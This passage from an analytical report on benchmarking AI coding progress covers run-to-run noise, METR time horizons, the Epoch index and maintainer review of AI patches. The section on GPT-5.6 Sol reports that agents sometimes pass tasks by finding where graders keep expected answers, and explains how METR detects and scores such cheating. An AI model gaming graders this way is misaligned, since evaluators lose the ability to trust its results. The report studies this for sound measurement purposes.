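The same model in the same harness can also score differently from one run to the next on the same tasks. The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, but small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which token that is.

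Bjarnason and colleagues followed two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a Django task. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second run searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Their study covered three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was mostly about 1.5 points. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ when single runs have a standard deviation σ, each model needs about

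15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, that is 2 runs for a difference of 5 points, 9 runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. The models in the study solved between roughly 16 and 64 per cent of the tasks. Noise should be lower for a model that solves nearly everything, because few of its tasks can then go either way.

Detecting tiny gains at the frontier takes far more runs than developers report. According to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, Anthropic also published a score of 81.42 per cent for Opus 4.6, from 25 trials with a modified prompt. With that score, Opus 4.6 is 0.5 points ahead of Opus 4.5 instead of 0.1 behind. A difference of half a point would take about 140 runs of each model to detect at typical noise, or about 30 at the lowest noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

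Repeated runs can also reveal progress that an average understates. *BC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in a specialised language for business software, compared the same two Claude models in one harness with five runs each. Opus 4.6's average score was 5.3 points higher, and the share of tasks it solved in all five runs was 11.9 points higher. A user who can't check every result may care more about the second figure.

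*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows how easily a single run can miss a real improvement. Agents were given a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked to make it more accurate. Three agents each did this 52 times with GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times with the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model's programs were better on average, by 7 times the standard error of the difference. But this gain was smaller than the standard deviation between identical runs, so a comparison of one run of each model favoured the smaller model 28 per cent of the time. The experiment used only one task, and more runs cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the larger model's advantage shrank to less than half a standard deviation.

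### Which results companies publish

A company that announces a model also chooses which benchmarks to show and which earlier model to compare it with. OpenAI gave reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but it also chose their replacements. Such choices can create a gain by themselves. For example, if a tester ran a model ten times with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and published only the best run, the score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Companies have an incentive to prefer results that favour the new model, so selection is more likely to exaggerate progress than to produce a false plateau. An exception is a benchmark that a company keeps reporting after it has saturated, because any further gain has to be small.

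Version numbers don't measure progress either. Anthropic raised the number by 0.1 both from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, but in Vals AI's runs the second upgrade gained more than three times as many points as the first. Version numbers are even less useful for comparing product lines. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, while Claude Opus 5, with a lower version number, solved 99.4 per cent. This difference doesn't show a decline from one generation to the next, because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line and Opus a large one, and Dan and colleagues ran the two models in different harnesses.

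A difference between two versions is trustworthy under these conditions:

- One tester ran both models on the same edition of the benchmark, in the same harness and with the same limits on memory and time.
- The models belong to the same product line and had comparable effort settings and the same number of attempts.
- The difference is larger than the margin from a task-by-task comparison, or larger than about 5 points on 500 tasks if only the totals are available.
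- Each model ran several times, and the gain is clear against the variation between runs.
- The gain appears again in a second harness, or on a benchmark that the developer did not choose.

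## Task length and a combined index over several years

Coding benchmarks saturate too quickly for any one to show a trend over many years. METR avoids this problem by converting each model's results into a length of human working time, which has no upper limit. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, although METR's main series became unreliable in spring 2026, when METR had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't solve.

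### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR wanted to put models from 2019 and today on the same chart, so it needed both very easy and very hard tasks.

METR combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one HCAST task, the agent has to write functions that match payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing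 any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and METR's data give a human working time of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses either an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

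Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50 per cent chance.

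METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply that b is about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 completes 89 per cent of 10-minute tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code would often need less time.

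### The time horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR published a new edition of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table below come from that edition. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
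| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction and may therefore be slightly too high.

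The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in just under three years, which is far more than estimation error could produce. The change from one release to the next is much less certain. Opus 4.6's estimate is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but their intervals overlap between 5.3 and about 12 hours. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

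Cotra, who works at METR, also did not take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that progress had been faster than she expected. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. By March she considered this much too low. She pointed to the individual long tasks as well as the fitted curve. METR estimated that 19 of the suite's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

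### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The January edition gives shorter doubling times for recent years. The growth per year in the table below is calculated from METR's doubling times.

| Period | Edition | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.0 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
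| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of starting date. In the new edition, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is still at about 4 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes this flat year, so it is less steep than one that starts in 2024 and covers mainly the rapid rise that followed.

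By early 2024, this measure had barely grown for a year, which could have suggested a plateau. The fastest growth in the whole series came next. A flat year can therefore be a pause, especially when it covers only a few models.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. This made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and says it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

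Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is another reason to discount the 89-day figure. The leading models crossed most of that range in 2024. Lee gives a task length of about 40 minutes for o1, released that December. Part of the growth since 2024 was therefore unusually easy to achieve.

However, growth stayed fast after the models left that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Readings from later in 2026 are similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives four months. A doubling time of about four months, or roughly eightfold growth a year, therefore summarizes recent growth better than either 89 days or seven months.

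*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expected the slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, because a developer can multiply that budget many times over in a year only while it is a small part of the total. On this view, the recent speed is a temporary boost from a new stage of training, and growth would slow but not stop when the boost ends.

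### Problems with the tasks and the human times

The data is weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The January edition has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of them, one fewer than among the earlier 14, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Errors in the human times change the trend if they grow with task length. If every time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Suppose instead that tasks listed at eight hours really take four, while the times for one-hour tasks are right. Models whose horizon seems to have doubled three times, from one hour to eight, would then have doubled it only twice. METR believes that its times are probably too long overall, because its testers know less about a project than the people who work on it. It has too few measured times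 for long tasks to show whether the error grows with length.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers are a very small and biased sample, drawn from METR's own peers, and that the tasks are too artificial for the results to mean much. METR itself lists many of the same differences from real work: software grades every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that usable task lengths are far shorter on real research tasks inside AI companies.

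Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. METR, however, found that the time people needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, though it is a much poorer guide to any single task. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have succeeded roughly half the time on each. A 50 per cent horizon is therefore closer to the task length at which a model can do half of the tasks than to the length at which it does each task half the time.

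The harness makes a modest difference to the estimates. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's system, it ran the original tasks in both. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes are well inside the confidence intervals, but they are as large as the gain between some successive releases.

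The horizons are much shorter if users need a success rate above 50 per cent. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon and only a quarter longer than the previous best of 20 minutes. One reader of tdo's post took this as strong evidence against a forecast that the 80 per cent horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, because he could not see any model reaching eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The forecast was too early by only a few months, as Naam gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent, so the stricter standard shortens the horizons but barely changes how fast they grow.

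### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding where the grader keeps the expected answers. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such runs, and then has to decide how to score them.

How METR scores cheating makes little difference to the trend for most models, but it determines the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A third scoring method gave 71 hours.

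The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take about a year and a half to close at one doubling every four months. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it matches that of Opus 4.6 from February, and someone looking for a plateau could cite five months without improvement. If it is 270 hours, the horizon has grown more than 20-fold in the same five months. The strict score probably understates what Sol can do, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The lenient score counts work that Sol never did. Both higher values are also far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

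### The ceiling of METR's task suite

To locate a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails. When few failures remain, the data barely constrain the upper end of the curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the Mythos result as roughly 16 hours, but that figure is better read as a lower limit.

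The time-horizon series in this form can't show whether the growth rate changed after spring 2026, because models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both appear as "at least 16 hours".

In November 2026, METR released an updated plot that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. According to Newsroom America, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

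METR's finding of exponential growth is its best evidence against a bend since the spring, but the January edition showed that a new set of tasks alone can change the slope. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well the time humans take on tasks matches the tasks' difficulty for AI. They recommend this especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on time-horizon diagnostics and on how they estimated difficulty.

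### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch's index avoids human time altogether. It uses the same idea as item-response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. This puts models on one scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given.

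Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88 per cent. On a hard benchmark, B scores 12 per cent and model C scores 50 per cent. The logarithm of the odds is about 2 for a score of 88 per cent, 0 for 50 per cent and about -2 for 12 per cent. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is therefore about 2 units above A, and C is about 2 units above B. This puts C about 4 units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. When the easy benchmark saturates, the index can be extended using scores from the hard one.

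Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, moved to the top in November.

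A combined score can hide differences between fields. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software was below Fable 5.1's 167, so in September the overall and software records belonged to different companies.

Epoch found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report mainly about how its researchers use coding agents, OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and finds growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The small gap between 14 and 16.4 may come from different starting dates or different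 sets of tests.

### Smaller steps and faster progress

The index also provides a real example of how gains per release differ from gains per year. The following figures are calculated from Epoch's table of record scores, but Epoch did not publish them. A record here means a model from any company that scored higher than every model before it.

| | GPT-4 to o1 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
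| Period | March 2023 to December 2024 | August 2025 to April 2026 |
| New records | 7 | 10 |
| Average gain per record | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Records per year | about 4 | about 14 |
| Gain per year | about 10 points | about 16 points |

The average step shrank by more than half, but records came more than three times as often, so the yearly rate rose by about 60 per cent.

The steps between records could have become smaller even if each company kept improving its models by the same amount. When more companies are close to the frontier, a new record tends to beat the previous one by less. For example, if two companies each gain 4 points every four months, but release two months apart and stay level on average, a new record appears every two months and is about 2 points higher than the last. A table of records can't separate this effect from smaller gains within each company.

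Naam relates the index to task length with a rule of thumb from the models that METR tested, in which about 5 points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A gain of 14 to 16 points a year then means a doubling every 3.8 to 4.3 months, which matches the later readings of METR's series. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule was fitted to the same models.

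By the same rule, a typical new record, which improves on the last by 1.1 points, corresponds to tasks about 16 per cent longer. METR's tests cannot detect a single step of that size, because its estimates can be off by a factor of two or more. But 14 such steps in a year would multiply the horizon more than eightfold.

The index also covers the months for which METR's older suite is no longer reliable. Ten records of 1.1 points put GPT-5.5 Pro at about 161 in April 2026, and Astra reached 166 in early September. That is 5 points in a little over four months, or about 14 a year, so the best public score showed no clear slowdown over the summer. Because of rounding, the true gain could be from 4 to 6 points, or 11 to 17 a year. This rules out a standstill, but a mild slowdown would be hard to detect over such a short period.

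### Faster growth inside Anthropic

METR also examined whether Anthropic had sped up more than the public scores show. Its researchers had access to unpublished data and staff at the company from August to October 2026, and in November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

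The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that data from public models alone could also show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

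dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and trend lines. He found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The two descriptions have different consequences. A jump raises the level once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it, so some of the 1.9-fold acceleration could disappear from later estimates if the jump was a one-off.

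As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look better by comparison, but that progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. Overall, METR estimates that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

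Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The acceleration also doesn't appear in Epoch's public index, where the leading score has risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier itself. The unreleased models could also explain the difference, since Epoch's public figures exclude them. Either way, the assessment is evidence against a plateau at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the whole field is speeding up.

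### What a point on the index means

The index has no natural unit. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that this undermines claims of both acceleration and plateaus. Saying that progress is slowing requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

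Whether progress looks steady, accelerating or slowing can depend on the scale, even when every scale ranks the models in the same order. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 130, 140 and 150 on the index, a steady gain of 10 points a year. By the rule of thumb, 10 points multiply the task length by four, so the same models might manage tasks of 10, 40 and 160 minutes, and the yearly gain grows from 30 minutes to 120. On a fixed benchmark they might score 80, 92 and 97 per cent, so the gain shrinks from 12 points to 5.

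Gregory Lewis therefore thinks such data can't settle how fast AI is progressing or whether it is hitting a wall. This is a serious objection to claims about the rate of progress. Epoch's 15 points a year after April 2024 represent faster progress than the 8 points a year before only if a point at 145 is worth about as much as a point at 125. The objection matters less to whether progress has stopped, because we can judge that from the order of models' scores alone. New models kept beating the previous best throughout 2025 and 2026, on both old and new tests. The release-pace example also still partly holds. Records arrived about three times as often, whatever a point is worth, so smaller steps alone don't show slower progress.

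Combining benchmarks in an index limits the effect of a fault in any one of them. Faulty tasks that hold down scores on one coding benchmark have less effect on the index, and a company that trains its model for one popular test gains little overall. But combining benchmarks does not remove a fault that most of them share. Nearly all benchmarks use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and these tasks also suit reinforcement learning best. If models improve faster on such tasks than on other work, the index will overstate the general rate of progress, however many benchmarks Epoch adds. METR's time horizons have the same bias, so the two measures could show similar progress and both overstate it.

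## Whether the gains appear outside automatic tests

Code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain or may break something the tests don't cover. If models had improved only at passing tests, their scores would keep rising while the programmers who use them saw little benefit.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether project maintainers would merge AI patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR used cold emails to recruit four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models' pass rates on those 95 are close to their rates on the full set.

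The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests, and METR used the other 31 only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with any pull request. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards being acceptable.

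The review differed from a real one in two ways. The patches were for old versions of the projects, so the usual automatic checks were not running. METR instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because nobody had told the agents to write any.

To measure how much reviewers disagree, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. On average they rated these patches as 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so many rejections were probably over a final detail on which reviewers differ. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. For example, a model with acceptable patches for 34 per cent of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

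After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent rate for human patches, which is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. A gap therefore remains under any plausible correction, but its size is approximate. When METR also counted every patch that maintainers rated at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half of their automatic ones.

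### Did acceptance rise more slowly?

A constant gap between acceptance and the automatic score would make models less useful than their scores imply, but it wouldn't slow their progress, so the trend in the gap matters more for judging whether there is a plateau. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from 28 points a year slower to 20 points a year faster.

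The results also differ across the three projects. Acceptance rose more slowly than the automatic score in Sphinx, by 21 points a year, and in pytest, by 24. In scikit-learn it rose 12 points a year faster, but that figure is very noisy.

The share of passing patches that maintainers accepted stayed about the same, or rose slightly, as models improved, so the difference in trend, even if real, doesn't show that newer models pass tests with worse code. Judging by the number of passing patches from each model, the automatic score on these 95 tasks rose by about 28 points a year. Maintainers would have merged patches for about 40 per cent as many tasks as the tests passed. If that share had been the same for every model, acceptance before adjustment would have risen by only 11 points a year, 17 points more slowly than the automatic score. METR measured a slightly smaller difference of 15.5 points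 before adjustment.

Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection changed. On many tasks, the older model's patch had failed the tests, while the newer model's patch passed them and was rejected only for code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

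METR also converted both sets of results into 50 per cent time horizons, using the SWE-bench reviewers' estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
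| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR considers only the difference in level reliable here. SWE-bench Verified tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so several of these horizons are extrapolations. The last column also rises and falls from model to model with no clear trend.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style and project conventions.

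### The claim that merge rates stopped rising

An online re-analysis of METR's acceptance rates drew the much stronger conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author compared three descriptions of the data: a gently rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant rate. To compare them fairly, they used leave-one-out testing, which fits each description to all the language models except one, predicts the missing model's rate, and repeats this for every model. The Brier score is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

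| Description | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |
| One step up | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |

The typical errors in the last column are the square roots of the scores. They differ by less than 1.5 points, while chance alone moves a model's adjusted acceptance rate by about 6 points with only 95 tasks.

The winning description is also hard to believe, because a constant rate would mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, wrote code as acceptable as that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found a large increase in accepted patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, and the re-analysis also suggests a step up around that time. If the winning description misses this increase, the test could miss later ones too.

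The release dates explain this result. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of 2025, and the fifth came out eight months before them. When the test leaves out the early model, the rising line extends far beyond the remaining data, so small errors in its slope become large errors in the prediction. A constant is much less sensitive to the omission. With these dates and this much noise, the constant would on average predict as well as the line even if acceptance were rising by 12 points a year. METR's fitted trend implies about 18 points a year, not far above that rate.

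Differences between product lines add more noise. The series starts with two mid-priced Claude Sonnet models, followed by a large Opus, another company's model, and another Sonnet.

The claim of "over a year" also goes beyond the data. The apparently flat stretch runs from February to September 2025. The author counted up to March 2026, but METR had reviewed no model released after Sonnet 4.5. Many programmers reported a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, released in the following months. The author replied that people had made similar claims throughout 2025, when the merge rates showed no clear gain. That is a fair reason to want measurements instead of impressions, but METR's five data points are compatible with both stagnation and substantial progress.

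### FrontierCode and maintainers' standards

FrontierCode covers the 2026 models that METR's study lacks. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 projects.

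Each task has a list of criteria that a patch should meet. Some are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. The rest concern qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A model's average score therefore cannot exceed the share of its patches that pass every blocker. For example, if 60 per cent of a model's patches pass every blocker and those patches meet three quarters of the criteria by weight, the model scores 45 per cent.

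FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check whether the code works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't detect the fault. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how large the patch may be. A language model judges matters such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions. For open-ended tasks, another language model adapts the tests to the names the agent has chosen, so that a sound solution doesn't fail because a function has an unexpected name.

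One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, requires the agent to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. This produces the same output as using the function for every line, so a test of the output would pass. But if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. Using the function for the whole message is one of the task's blockers.

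In June, Lu and colleagues reported these scores for the full set of 150 tasks and for the hardest 100 and 50.

| Model | Hardest 50 | Hardest 100 | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | | |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's runs, so these stricter standards leave far more room for improvement. Scores under them depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since the same model scores 13 per cent on one subset and 52 per cent on the full set. The scores also don't measure the share of real contributions that maintainers would accept, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches and a strict list of criteria would probably reject some merged human code as well.

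Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55 per cent more projects than version 1.1 and has 43 per cent more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged change.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should work out for itself. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Many other benchmarks give far more detailed instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 names the functions to build, lists the cases that the hidden tests will cover, and requires code at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

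| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

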